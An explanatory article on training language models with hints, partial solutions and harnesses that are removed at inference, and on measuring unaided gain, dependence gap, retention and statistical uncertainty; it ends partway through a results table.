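# Training with supplied reasoning and removing it at inference: which gains remain, and how to measure dependence on hints

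## What does it mean to train with supplied reasoning and then remove it?

Developers often train large language models on *supplied reasoning*, meaning reasoning that the models did not produce: worked solutions, partial solutions, hints, instructions for a skill, or a stronger model's explanations. This text is usually available only during training. At *inference*, when people use the trained model, a new problem comes without a solution to draw hints from. Performance then depends on whether training changed the model's weights enough for it to do unaided what it previously did only with support, a change that researchers call *internalisation*.

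Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from geometry. A segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis. One line joins the fixed point P(0, 1) to A, and another joins the fixed point Q(1, 2) to B. The task is to find the equation of the curve that R, the point where the lines meet, traces out. A model can receive this problem in three forms:

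- The problem alone.
- The problem with a strategic hint: write the position of R in terms of a parameter a, then eliminate a.
- The problem with half of a worked solution: place A at (a, 0) and B at (a + 1, 0), so that line PA is y = 1 − x/a and line QB is y = 2 − 2(x − 1)/a.

The half solution leaves only some algebra. Setting the two expressions equal gives x = a + 2 and y = −2/a, and eliminating a gives y = −2/(x − 2). With the strategic hint, the model still has to choose the parameter and find both lines before it reaches that algebra. Xia and colleagues added hints only to problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts without one. One attempt in eight succeeded with the strategic hint, compared with three in eight with a 108-word hint that fixed the coordinates and laid out the steps, though the two figures come from separate training runs.

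In all three forms, the model normally writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before its final answer. The equation y = 1 − x/a is supplied reasoning when it is in the prompt, and part of the chain of thought when the model writes it.

### What exactly goes away

"Removing the support" can refer to outside text, to the model's own written reasoning, or to a program that runs around the model.

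Removing outside text means deleting the hint, partial solution or instructions from the prompt. The model can still write as long a chain of thought as before.

Removing the model's own written reasoning makes it answer immediately, or after meaningless filler that replaces the reasoning. The prompt may stay the same, but the model loses successive computation. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next, so a long chain of reasoning allows many more rounds of processing than an immediate answer.

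A *harness* is an outside program that calls the model repeatedly, keeps track of the results and decides what goes into the next call. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) used one for mathematics in which one call writes a plan and another solves the problem from that plan. On four sets of competition problems, it raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 25.6% to 43.5% without changing its weights. Because the gain came from the procedure, the model may lose all of it when the harness is removed.

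An experiment can remove several things at once. A second harness in the same work, for classifying legal cases and chemical reactions, looks up similar labelled examples and puts them in the prompt. Switching it off removes both those examples and the procedure.

Confusing these removals makes compatible results seem to disagree about whether a model can do without support. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training only on problems with part of a solution attached also raised accuracy on the original problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proved that on some tasks no training lets a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keep its accuracy once the content of its chain of thought is gone. The results are compatible because the theorem is about models that have lost that content, while the models in *Reuse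 your FLOPs* still wrote a chain of thought in the final test.

How well a model does without written reasoning also depends on the task. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained a model to add two 8-digit numbers directly, without the detailed instructions or written steps it had used before. Its accuracy on direct answers rose from 0% to 94.7%. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers tasks that need a long sequence of dependent steps, because a circuit of fixed depth can add two numbers.

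### The basic training methods

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights.

*Supervised fine-tuning* takes a finished text, such as a worked solution, and raises the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before. Every token provides a training signal, but the model is trained only to continue correct text. At inference it has to continue its own text, and after a first mistake it is continuing from a kind of text that training never covered. This problem is known as exposure bias. Robert and Qader's review of later methods, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), identifies it as the starting point for much of what followed.

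*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The student learns how likely the teacher considers each possible next token, which is more informative than a single correct one. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a solution to the geometry problem has reached "x = a" and only two continuations are in play, "+" and "−". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, D(teacher‖student) is 0.37 and D(student‖teacher) is 0.51. Both would be zero if the two models agreed. The direction affects what the student learns: minimising D(teacher‖student) pushes it to cover all the continuations that the teacher finds likely, while minimising D(student‖teacher) pushes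 it to settle on one of them. In *on-policy* distillation the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position, so the student gets corrections on the kind of text it will actually have to continue.

*Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer* needs no teacher. The model writes several attempts, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The weakness is that each attempt, often thousands of tokens long, gets a single score that doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

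### Why eight wrong answers give no update

A widely used algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developers of the DeepSeekMath model introduced. For each problem the model samples a group of attempts. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. Its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε),

where m is the mean reward in the group, s is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

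On the bare geometry problem all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0, and each advantage is (0 − 0)/ε = 0. The model has spent eight long attempts and the problem contributes nothing to learning. Eight correct answers have the same effect, since 1 − 1 is also 0. A hint that produces even one success changes the arithmetic:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
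|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A correct attempt gets the largest weight when it is the only one among the attempts at a problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, because of the division by the standard deviation, the hardest problems can give a strong signal if a few attempts succeed.

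Often no attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight attempts, this is 99% when p is one half, 7.7% when p is 1 in 100, and 0.8% when p is 1 in 1,000. When p is small, sampling more attempts raises this probability only roughly in proportion to their number, and each attempt requires computation. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a common set of training problems, and the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on fewer than half of the problems.

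This is the main reason to use hints in reinforcement learning. A hint raises p on problems where it would otherwise be close to zero. The increase can be abrupt. On five hard problems that Setlur and colleagues examined, accuracy stayed near zero as they supplied more of a correct solution, then jumped once the supplied part included a key step.

### Where the support appears during training

Training on sampled text has two steps. Some version of the model writes an attempt, and then the training procedure scores it and adjusts the weights. Methods differ in which inputs contain the supplied reasoning at each step.

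| Method | Input when writing | Student's input when the weights change | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with hints | Problem and hint | Problem and hint | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Context distillation | Problem and support | Problem, with little or no support | Output that the model produced with support |
| On-policy self-distillation | Problem alone | Problem alone | Token probabilities from a copy whose input includes the support |

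In reinforcement learning with hints, the model receives, for example, the opening of a human-written solution and has to finish it. Training makes correct completions more probable when the model is given both the problem and that opening. These updates don't train the model on the problem alone, so it can improve at solving the problem without the hint only because the same weights process both inputs. Qu and colleagues therefore mix the original problems with the hinted versions during training. They use the human solution only as context and never train the model to reproduce it, because they found that it made a poor training target.

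Context distillation trains the model directly on inputs without the extra help. In the method of Snell and colleagues, the teacher and student start with the same weights but have different prompts. The teacher's prompt contains detailed instructions and examples, and the student learns to produce the teacher's output from a much shorter prompt. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, a filter can remove it so that the student trains only on the final answer. In a test that removed task instructions, distillation raised the student's score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, which had the instructions.

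*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents, models that act step by step in an environment such as a simulated household. The agent first acts with a written skill in its prompt. If the skill improved results on that task, the agent then learns to take the useful actions without the skill in its prompt. The selection step matters because a written skill can change what an agent writes without improving its actions.

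On-policy self-distillation supplies the reference solution only when the model's attempt is scored. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also includes the reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14) and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an attempt. For each token in it, the teacher computes next-token probabilities without generating any text of its own, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Every token gets a training signal, even if all the attempts are wrong. However, the teacher's probabilities can reflect facts that the student cannot work out, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

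*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by how they use the better-informed copy of the model. The copy can serve as a target for imitation, sample attempts, or supply a weight that rescales the advantages in ordinary reinforcement learning. Weighting belongs next to self-distillation in the table because the student writes its attempts from the problem alone and the support is used only in scoring.

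### Learning using privileged information

The general idea is older than large language models. Vapnik introduced an earlier version as "learning using hidden information", and Vapnik and Vashist (2009) developed it in *A new learning paradigm* as "learning using privileged information", meaning information available in training but absent at inference. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, while their scheme used triplets (x, x⋆, y), where x⋆ is a teacher's additional comment on the example.

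*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy. The input x is an image of tissue, the label y is cancer or no cancer, and x⋆ is a pathologist's written report. The trained classifier has to work from the image alone because decisions during surgery cannot wait for a report.

They also explain why the report might speed up learning. If some rule available to the learner classifies every training example correctly, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If no such rule exists, the relevant term shrinks only as 1/√n. They estimate that reaching a bound of the same order would take 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The second case is slower partly because the learner has to estimate how badly each training example violates the rule it is learning. An ideal teacher who supplied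 those amounts would restore the 1/n rate. A real teacher cannot supply them, but a report may help the learner estimate them.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, connected this work to distillation. Their procedure, generalised distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label y from the privileged description x⋆.
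2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each training example.
3. Train a student on the ordinary input x to match a weighted mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities.

In ordinary distillation, the teacher's input x⋆ is the same as the student's input x, and the teacher is a larger model than the student. In learning with privileged information, x⋆ is a richer description and the teacher is a simpler model. On-policy self-distillation uses one language model as both teacher and student, so the teacher's advantage comes entirely from its prompt.

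Lopez-Paz and colleagues also considered training the student to predict the report from the image and then using the predicted report at inference. They set this aside because writing the report is probably harder than making the diagnosis.

A language model receives the problem and the hint in the same prompt, so training with hints can improve its use of hints without improving its ability to solve the problem alone. The image classifier cannot come to depend on a report in this way because it has no input for one.

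### Reasons to remove the support

One reason to remove the supplied text is to reduce computation at inference. Snell and colleagues point out that instructions and written reasoning steps can be more than ten times as long as the task input, and a model has to process them on every use. In their test with task instructions, the student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens at inference than the teacher. For agents that look up written skills as they work, retrieval also adds delays and another system to maintain.

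Often the support does not exist. Half of a worked solution is available only for a problem that someone has already solved, and people rarely need a model for such problems.

Removing the supplied reasoning also provides evidence of what the model can do alone. A model that reaches y = −2/(x − 2) from the half solution has shown that it can find where two given lines meet, but not that it could have set up the problem. The same uncertainty arises with a harness. Zhao, Ma and Zhang observe that the combined system can improve while the model inside it remains brittle. They also identify a kind of support that training cannot replace. A model may learn to plan or check its work without a harness, but it cannot store the result of a live search in its weights before anyone has run the search.

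## How do you measure how much of a gain survives removal?

The basic experiment tests a model with and without hints, both before and after training. A fifth test evaluates a *matched control*, a model trained on the same problems with the same method and compute but without the supplied reasoning. The invented results below, all for the same test problems, illustrate the design.

| Model | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints |
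|---|---|---|
| Starting model | S₀ = 20% | S₁ = 45% |
| Model trained with hints | T₀ = 35% | T₁ = 65% |
| Matched control | C₀ = 31% | optional |

Four quantities follow from these accuracies:

- Unaided gain = T₀ − S₀ = 35 − 20 = 15 points.
- Dependence gap = T₁ − T₀ = 65 − 35 = 30 points.
- Retention = (T₀ − S₀) / (T₁ − S₀) = 15/45 = 33%.
- Contribution of the supplied reasoning = T₀ − C₀ = 35 − 31 = 4 points.

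The control, trained without hints, gained 11 points. Ordinary training on these problems therefore explains most of the 15-point unaided gain, and the hints added only 4 points.

The denominator of retention, 45 points, is the whole improvement from the unaided starting model to the aided trained model. It equals the unaided gain plus the dependence gap. Dividing instead by the 25 points that the starting model gained from hints would put retention at 60%, so a report of retention has to include the formula.

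The same design works for a harness or for a model's own written reasoning, as long as each comparison removes only one kind of support.

In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the four tests without the control. Their agents learned from a copy of themselves whose prompt also held lessons and examples from past attempts. The main comparison was T₀ − S₁, the trained model's score without this context minus the starting model's score with it. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the trained model scored 14.5 points higher at 8 billion parameters and 8.9 points higher at 14 billion. On ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, the larger trained model tied with the starting model, and restoring the context added 6.1 points. On SearchQA, a question-answering test with a search tool, the trained model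 did not score higher at either size.

T₀ − S₁ is a demanding comparison, which the hypothetical model would fail by 10 points despite its 15-point unaided gain. But a positive result doesn't isolate the effect of the context, because other effects of training can also raise T₀.

### How each number can mislead

The dependence gap shrinks when either unaided accuracy rises or aided accuracy falls. Suppose further training cuts the invented model's aided accuracy from 65% to 40% and leaves its unaided accuracy at 35%. The gap drops from 30 points to 5, and retention rises from 33% to 75%, although the model solves no more problems alone than before. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks the gap during training and treats a value near zero as a sign of internalisation. The gap is zero if a model acts identically with and without a skill, but it is also zero if the model fails every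 task in both conditions.

The gap can also widen while a model improves. In the example, it was 25 points before training and 30 points after, because accuracy rose by 15 points without hints and by 20 points with them. The model became better both at the problems and at using hints. Testing the control with hints would help show how much of the improvement in using hints came from practice with them.

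Retention becomes unstable when its denominator, the aided gain, is small. If the trained model scores 3 points above the starting model's unaided accuracy with hints and 2 points above it without them, retention is 67%. On a 500-problem test, five fewer correct unaided answers would lower the unaided gain to 1 point and retention to 33%. Retention can also exceed 100% if hints make the trained model worse, and it has no useful meaning if the aided gain is zero or negative.

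The unaided gain includes any improvement that training would have produced without the supplied reasoning. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B by on-policy self-distillation with and without a reference solution in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy rose 3.1 points above the starting model with a polished solution and 1.8 points with none, so the solution contributed 1.3 points. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that students often did as well or better when their teacher did not have the solution.

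The contribution can be positive even when training has made the model worse. When Zhang and colleagues experimented on a second model, SmolLM3-3B, all the trained versions were performing worse than the starting model by step 100. Those trained with full reasoning traces had declined least, so comparing them only with the control would have made the training look successful.

The contribution also depends on what the control could learn. In reinforcement learning on very hard problems, a control without hints may learn almost nothing because it rarely succeeds. A large contribution then shows that hints got learning started, but more attempts per problem or easier problems might have done the same. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore included a run on the hard problems alone when it tested training with partial solutions.

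In self-distillation, a control trained without the solution may not change at all, because the teacher and student can be identical, which leaves no mismatch to reduce. The control is then the starting model, and the contribution equals the unaided gain. To check whether the content of a solution matters, an experimenter can give the teacher a solution to another problem. Zhang and colleagues did this with texts of matched length, and accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the right solutions.

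### One attempt or several

The accuracies above are pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves each half the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, model A reaches 99.6% and model B stays at 50%.

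Comparing pass@1 and pass@k before and after training helps show what kind of gain has survived. If pass@1 rises and pass@k at large k does not, training has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If pass@k also rises, the model is finding answers it almost never found before. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on easy problems reduced pass@k at large k below the starting model's level.

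An unreliable model can still have a high pass@k. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a pass@8 of 34%. Guessing can also inflate pass@k. Random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question give a pass@8 of 90%.

Avg@k, despite its similar name, is the mean accuracy over k answers to each problem. It estimates pass@1 with less noise.

### Is a four-point difference real?

The test problems are a sample, and another equally good sample would give somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a model with accuracy a on n independent problems, answered once each, the standard error is

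√(a(1 − a)/n).

With 500 problems, the standard error is 2.13 points for the trained model at 35% and 2.07 points for the control at 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.13² + 2.07²) = 2.97 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.8 points. The estimated contribution of the hints is thus 4 ± 5.8 points, which is compatible with no contribution. Each model would have to answer about 2,200 problems for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

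Pairing the answers helps. If both models take the same 500 problems, the analysis can use the difference on each problem, so that variation in difficulty partly cancels out. Suppose both models solve 108 problems, only the trained model solves another 67, and only the control solves another 47. The scores are still 35% and 31%. The paired standard error is

√((d − Δ²)/n),

where d is the share of problems that exactly one model solved, here 114/500, and Δ is the difference in accuracy, 0.04. The result is 2.13 points, and the margin falls from 5.8 to 4.2. The interval still includes zero, but only just. This is a typical saving: Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of one model alone.

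Sampling several answers to each problem narrows the interval further. Wang distinguishes the noise due to the choice of problems from the noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. If it is exactly half in the invented example, the choice of problems accounts for one fifth of the variance and the answers account for four fifths. Sampling eight answers per problem divides the answers' part by eight, so the total variance falls to 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of its former value. The margin shrinks from 4.2 to 2.3 points, so the 4-point contribution now clearly differs from zero.

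Sampling more answers to each problem cannot remove the noise from the choice of problems. Running the same benchmark ten times and reporting the spread measures only the noise in the answers, so it can make a result look more certain than it is. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, as a substitute for more answers, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between problems.

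These formulas treat the problems as independent. But tests often contain groups of related questions, such as ten translations of one problem, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right. For the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, Miller found that accounting for such groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Likewise, testing 100 problems with five hints each gives 500 results, but they are not independent. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

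### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap handles pairing, groups and ratios such as retention in one procedure:

1. Draw 500 problems at random from the 500 test problems, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the test contains groups of related problems, draw whole groups.
2. For each problem drawn, take the results from all five tests.
3. Recalculate the unaided gain, dependence gap, retention and contribution.
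4. Repeat this thousands of times (Zhang and colleagues used 10,000) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values for each quantity.

If the denominator of retention is close to zero, the recalculated values will vary widely, and the interval will be too wide for the ratio to mean much. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives formulas that extend the paired analysis to more than two models. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that calculates paired and grouped intervals from per-question evaluation results.

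Neither a bootstrap nor a formula can make a very small test reliable. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three benchmarks, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on AIME and another small test. The gains that several papers had reported from reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within that model's own range of scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

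*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are also unreliable on such tests. This is a serious issue in research on hints, which focuses on problems that the starting model almost never solves. If a model scores 0 out of 30, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail. But a model that solves each problem 10% of the time has a 4% chance of getting that score.

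Selecting hard problems creates a further bias. A problem that a model solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of passing a filter that keeps only problems with eight failures in eight attempts. If the experimenter then records the starting accuracy as zero, the measured gain includes problems the starting model would have solved on new attempts without any training. Sampling the starting model again after selection corrects this. When Qiu and Agarwal gave their smallest model fresh attempts at problems it had failed 12 times, it solved 2.9% without help.

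### Repeating the training

These intervals describe particular trained models. Training again with a different seed would change the order of examples and the sampled attempts, and so produce a different model. Wang found that on one benchmark, models that differed only in their training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than chance would predict. A significant difference between one hinted run and one control run may therefore be due to the seed.

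Suppose three hinted runs beat their matched controls by 1, 4 and 7 points. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is 3/√3 = 1.73. With three pairs, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 rather than 1.96, which gives a margin of 7.4 points. Three seeds can therefore establish only large or very consistent effects. Zhang and colleagues average the seeds and report intervals over problems, which show whether these trained models would differ on new problems. They separately check the results with intervals over seeds, which show whether the method would work again in new training runs.

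Testing many kinds of support raises the chance of a false positive. With six independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 26%. Zhang and colleagues compared six forms of reference with the control. The polished solution contributed 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 2.41, which excludes zero. But the result was not significant after Holm's correction. The interval implies a p-value of about 2%, and the correction requires the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.05/6, or 0.8%.

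### What to hold fixed

Removing a hint also changes the format of the prompt. A model that always saw a hint section in training may do worse when the section disappears, even if it can solve the problem without the hint. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem in small neural networks. The task is to multiply 12 of 25 input values, and another 11 inputs hold hints. At test time, random noise replaces the hints, so the input stays the same size but contains no useful hint.

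For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a hint written for another problem. Such a hint can also affect accuracy. When Qiu and Agarwal asked models to continue from a mistaken solution, an unrelated solution in the prompt lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points compared with no solution. Testing both with no hint and with an irrelevant one separates the loss of useful content from the effect of a changed prompt.

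Response length matters because most tests limit how many tokens a model can write. A model that receives half a solution has less left to write, so a tight limit cuts off more unaided answers than aided ones and exaggerates the dependence gap. Length can also affect which training method looks better. When Zhang and colleagues had their Qwen models answer directly, the control beat the model trained with full reasoning traces by 10.8 points. But the control also wrote longer responses, and the trace-trained model scored higher when only the first 4,096 tokens were graded.

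Many recent models have a *thinking mode*, a setting that makes them write a separate reasoning block before the response. SmolLM3-3B trained with full traces was 2 points better than the control with thinking mode on and 10.6 points worse with it off. Comparing an aided test in one mode with an unaided test in the other would mix the effect of removing the aid with the effect of changing modes.

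The methods being compared should also use the same number of model calls. Zhou and colleagues compared their trained 8-billion-parameter model with Reflexion, which lets a model review a failed attempt and try again without changing its weights. On ALFWorld, Reflexion scored 66.1% with one attempt, 76.0% with two and 80.7% with three. The trained model scored 76.6% with one attempt, so it looks clearly better than Reflexion with one attempt but somewhat worse than Reflexion with three.

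Overlap between training and test problems can inflate any score, but it especially biases the contribution. The model trained with supplied reasoning may have seen a worked solution to a test problem, while the control saw only the problem and perhaps its final answer. The difference between their scores would then partly measure memory. Testing on new problems reduces this risk. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one. They also found that changing the temperature could shift scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware by up to 8.

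Every condition needs the same rule for choosing a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training. In one of Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, success peaked at 80.3% in the seventh round and fell to 0% in the tenth. Zhang and colleagues at first saw an advantage of about 4 points from scoring more of each response during training, but they had compared checkpoints from different steps. At the same step, the advantage was less than 1 point.

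### A minimum report

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Accuracies | Starting and trained models with and without support, and the matched control without it |
| Derived quantities | Unaided gain, dependence gap and contribution, each with a 95% paired interval; retention with its formula, numerator and denominator |
| Test problems | Number of problems and of related groups, selection rule, fresh baseline after selection, check for overlap with training data |
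| Answers | Number sampled per problem, temperature, and the value of k for any pass@k |
| Control | What it saw in training, and whether compute was matched by updates, attempts or tokens |
| Training runs | Number of seeds in each condition, result for each seed, rule for choosing checkpoints, number of variants tried |
| Test conditions | Full prompts with and without support, thinking mode, token limit, share of responses cut off, number of model calls |

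## How can you tell whether an answer depends on a particular hint?

The dependence gap is an average over many problems, so it cannot show whether a model used a particular hint or which part of the hint mattered. The direct way to find out is to change only the hint and see whether the answers change. Each version needs several attempts because answers also vary by chance. If a model solves a problem half the time and the hint has no effect, a quarter of paired attempts will still be right with the hint and wrong without it.

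The geometry problem from earlier illustrates the main changes. Its answer is y = −2/(x − 2), and the hint places A at (a, 0) and B at (a + 1, 0).

| Change | In the geometry problem | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hint | Give the problem alone | The total effect of the hint, including the effect of a different prompt |
| Lengthen it by steps | Add the equation of line PA, then that of line QB | The step that the model could not supply itself |
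| Use a hint from another problem | Give coordinates for a trapezium | The effect of extra text, regardless of its content |
| Make it wrong | Place B at (a + 2, 0) | Whether the model follows the hint or checks it |
| Insert another model's reasoning | Put an outline where the model's own reasoning would go | Whether the model can work from reasoning it did not write |

A model that uses the wrong hint gets the curve xy = −(y − 1)(y − 4), so you can tell from its final answer that it used the hint.

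Removing the hint can understate how much its content helped, because extra text can lower accuracy by itself. Unrelated solutions had this effect in Qiu and Agarwal's tests. Replacing the hint with an unrelated one, instead of removing it, avoids this problem.

### Lengthening the hint

Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of graded hints on an 8-billion-parameter model that takes text, images and video. The model attempted each of about 8,000 training problems four times at every hint level.

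| Hint | Average correct out of 4 | Problems with all 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 25.56% |
| Concept or key feature of the image | 2.53 | 13.44% |
| Strategy | 2.66 | 12.25% |
| Theorem or formula | 2.70 | 10.08% |
| First concrete step | 2.87 | 8.96% |
| Complete solution | 3.96 | 0.20% |

Among the hints that stopped short of a full solution, pointing to the relevant concept produced most of the gain. Also giving the first concrete step added only 0.34 correct answers out of four. This suggests that the model could often use the necessary methods but failed to identify where to apply them. However, Kuaishou didn't test an unrelated hint, so some of the gain from the concept hint may come from the changed prompt. The gain from the full solution shows little about reasoning, because the model can copy the answer.

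For problems the model consistently fails, Kuaishou gives it these hints in order and trains it on the responses from the lowest level that produces a correct answer. Kuaishou treats that level as the minimum information the model needs, but one success is weak evidence for this. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time without help, it has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four new attempts, even with a useless hint. Adding the hints to reinforcement learning raised the model's average on OpenCompass, a collection of image benchmarks, from 79.4 to 80.1.

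Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, divided solutions by length instead. They tested Qwen3-4B on 472 mathematics problems with integer answers, using reasoning that the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had written for each problem. The prompt contained none of this reasoning, the first half of its tokens, all of it, or all of it plus the answer. Across five runs, accuracy rose with each addition and responses became much shorter. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

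Shorter responses suggest that the supplied reasoning replaced some of the model's own work. To check, Furuya and Tanimura measured how much the model's activations changed from one token to the next, giving most weight to the layers that transformed each token most. This measure is usually higher when the model reasons its way to a correct answer. As they supplied more reasoning, the measure fell among both correct and incorrect responses. The overall average fell with half the reasoning but returned almost to its original level with all of it, because more responses were then correct.

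The measure's fall within each group is consistent with the model doing less computation of its own, but the groups also changed as the help increased, because problems that the model could solve only with help joined the correct group. Comparing the measure on the same problem across conditions would remove this effect. Cutting a solution at half its tokens also ignores its structure. The first half may stop just before the key step on one problem and already contain the answer on another. In the experiment by Setlur and colleagues, accuracy jumped when a key step appeared, so an average over problems cut at arbitrary points can look smooth even if the effect on each problem is abrupt.

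### Making the hint wrong

A wrong hint can show whether a model copies the hint or solves the problem itself, because both give the same answer when the hint is correct. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, on 100 problems from each of four benchmarks. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer, which was sometimes wrong. They made wrong numerical answers by multiplying the right one by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, then adding a whole number between −100 and 100.

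On GSM-Hard, a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, Gemini scored 68.0% with no hint, 89.4% with a hint that gave the right answer, and 44.9% with a hint that gave a wrong one. The hints were worded the same except for the answer, so the 44.5-point difference between them is due to the answer given. On MATH-500, where Gemini scored 92.5% without a hint, the wrong hint lowered its score by only 4.8 points.

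These percentages cover only responses in the required format, so they sometimes make a large effect look small. On AIME problems, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 62.9% with the professor's wrong answer. But the number of correctly formatted responses fell from 73 to 35, so the number that were also correct fell from 50 to 22.

A wrong hint tests whether bad information misleads a model, which is not quite the same as whether the model depends on good information. A model might ignore an implausible number and still need a correct hint to solve the problem. GPT-4o behaved roughly this way on AIME, where its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 47.9% with the professor's right answer but only to 18.9% with his wrong answer.

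### Replacing the model's own reasoning

Hints usually appear in the prompt, before the model starts to reason. In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead put an outline written by another model in the thinking block, where the reasoning model would normally write its own reasoning. The outline gave the key points without calculations or a final answer. They then closed the block and let the reasoning model continue.

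They compared QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. To see whether a model resumed thinking, they counted the markers it produced to end a thinking block. On 100 problems from MATH-500, QwQ produced 171 of these markers when given outlines from a 3-billion-parameter model, and 89 when given outlines from Qwen-Max, a much stronger model. The larger distilled model produced none, and the smaller one produced at most three.

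Inserting an outline makes two changes at once: it supplies outside text and takes away the model's own reasoning. An empty thinking block helps separate them. The results on MATH-500 with outlines from Qwen-Plus, another large model, were:

| Content of the thinking block | QwQ-32B: accuracy | Tokens written | Distilled 32B model: accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 88.5% | 4,537 | 84.0% | 2,973 |
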